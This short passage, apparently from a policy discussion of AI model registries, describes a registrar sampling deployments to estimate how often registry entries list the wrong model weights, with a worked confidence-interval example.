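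The registrar would therefore have to inspect deployments to measure how accurately the registers link them to weights. If inspectors picked 100 deployments at random and found that ten ran different weights from those listed in their entries, the true error rate would probably be between 5% and 18%. That is precise enough to decide whether entries should expire sooner, though inspectors could sample only registered deployments.
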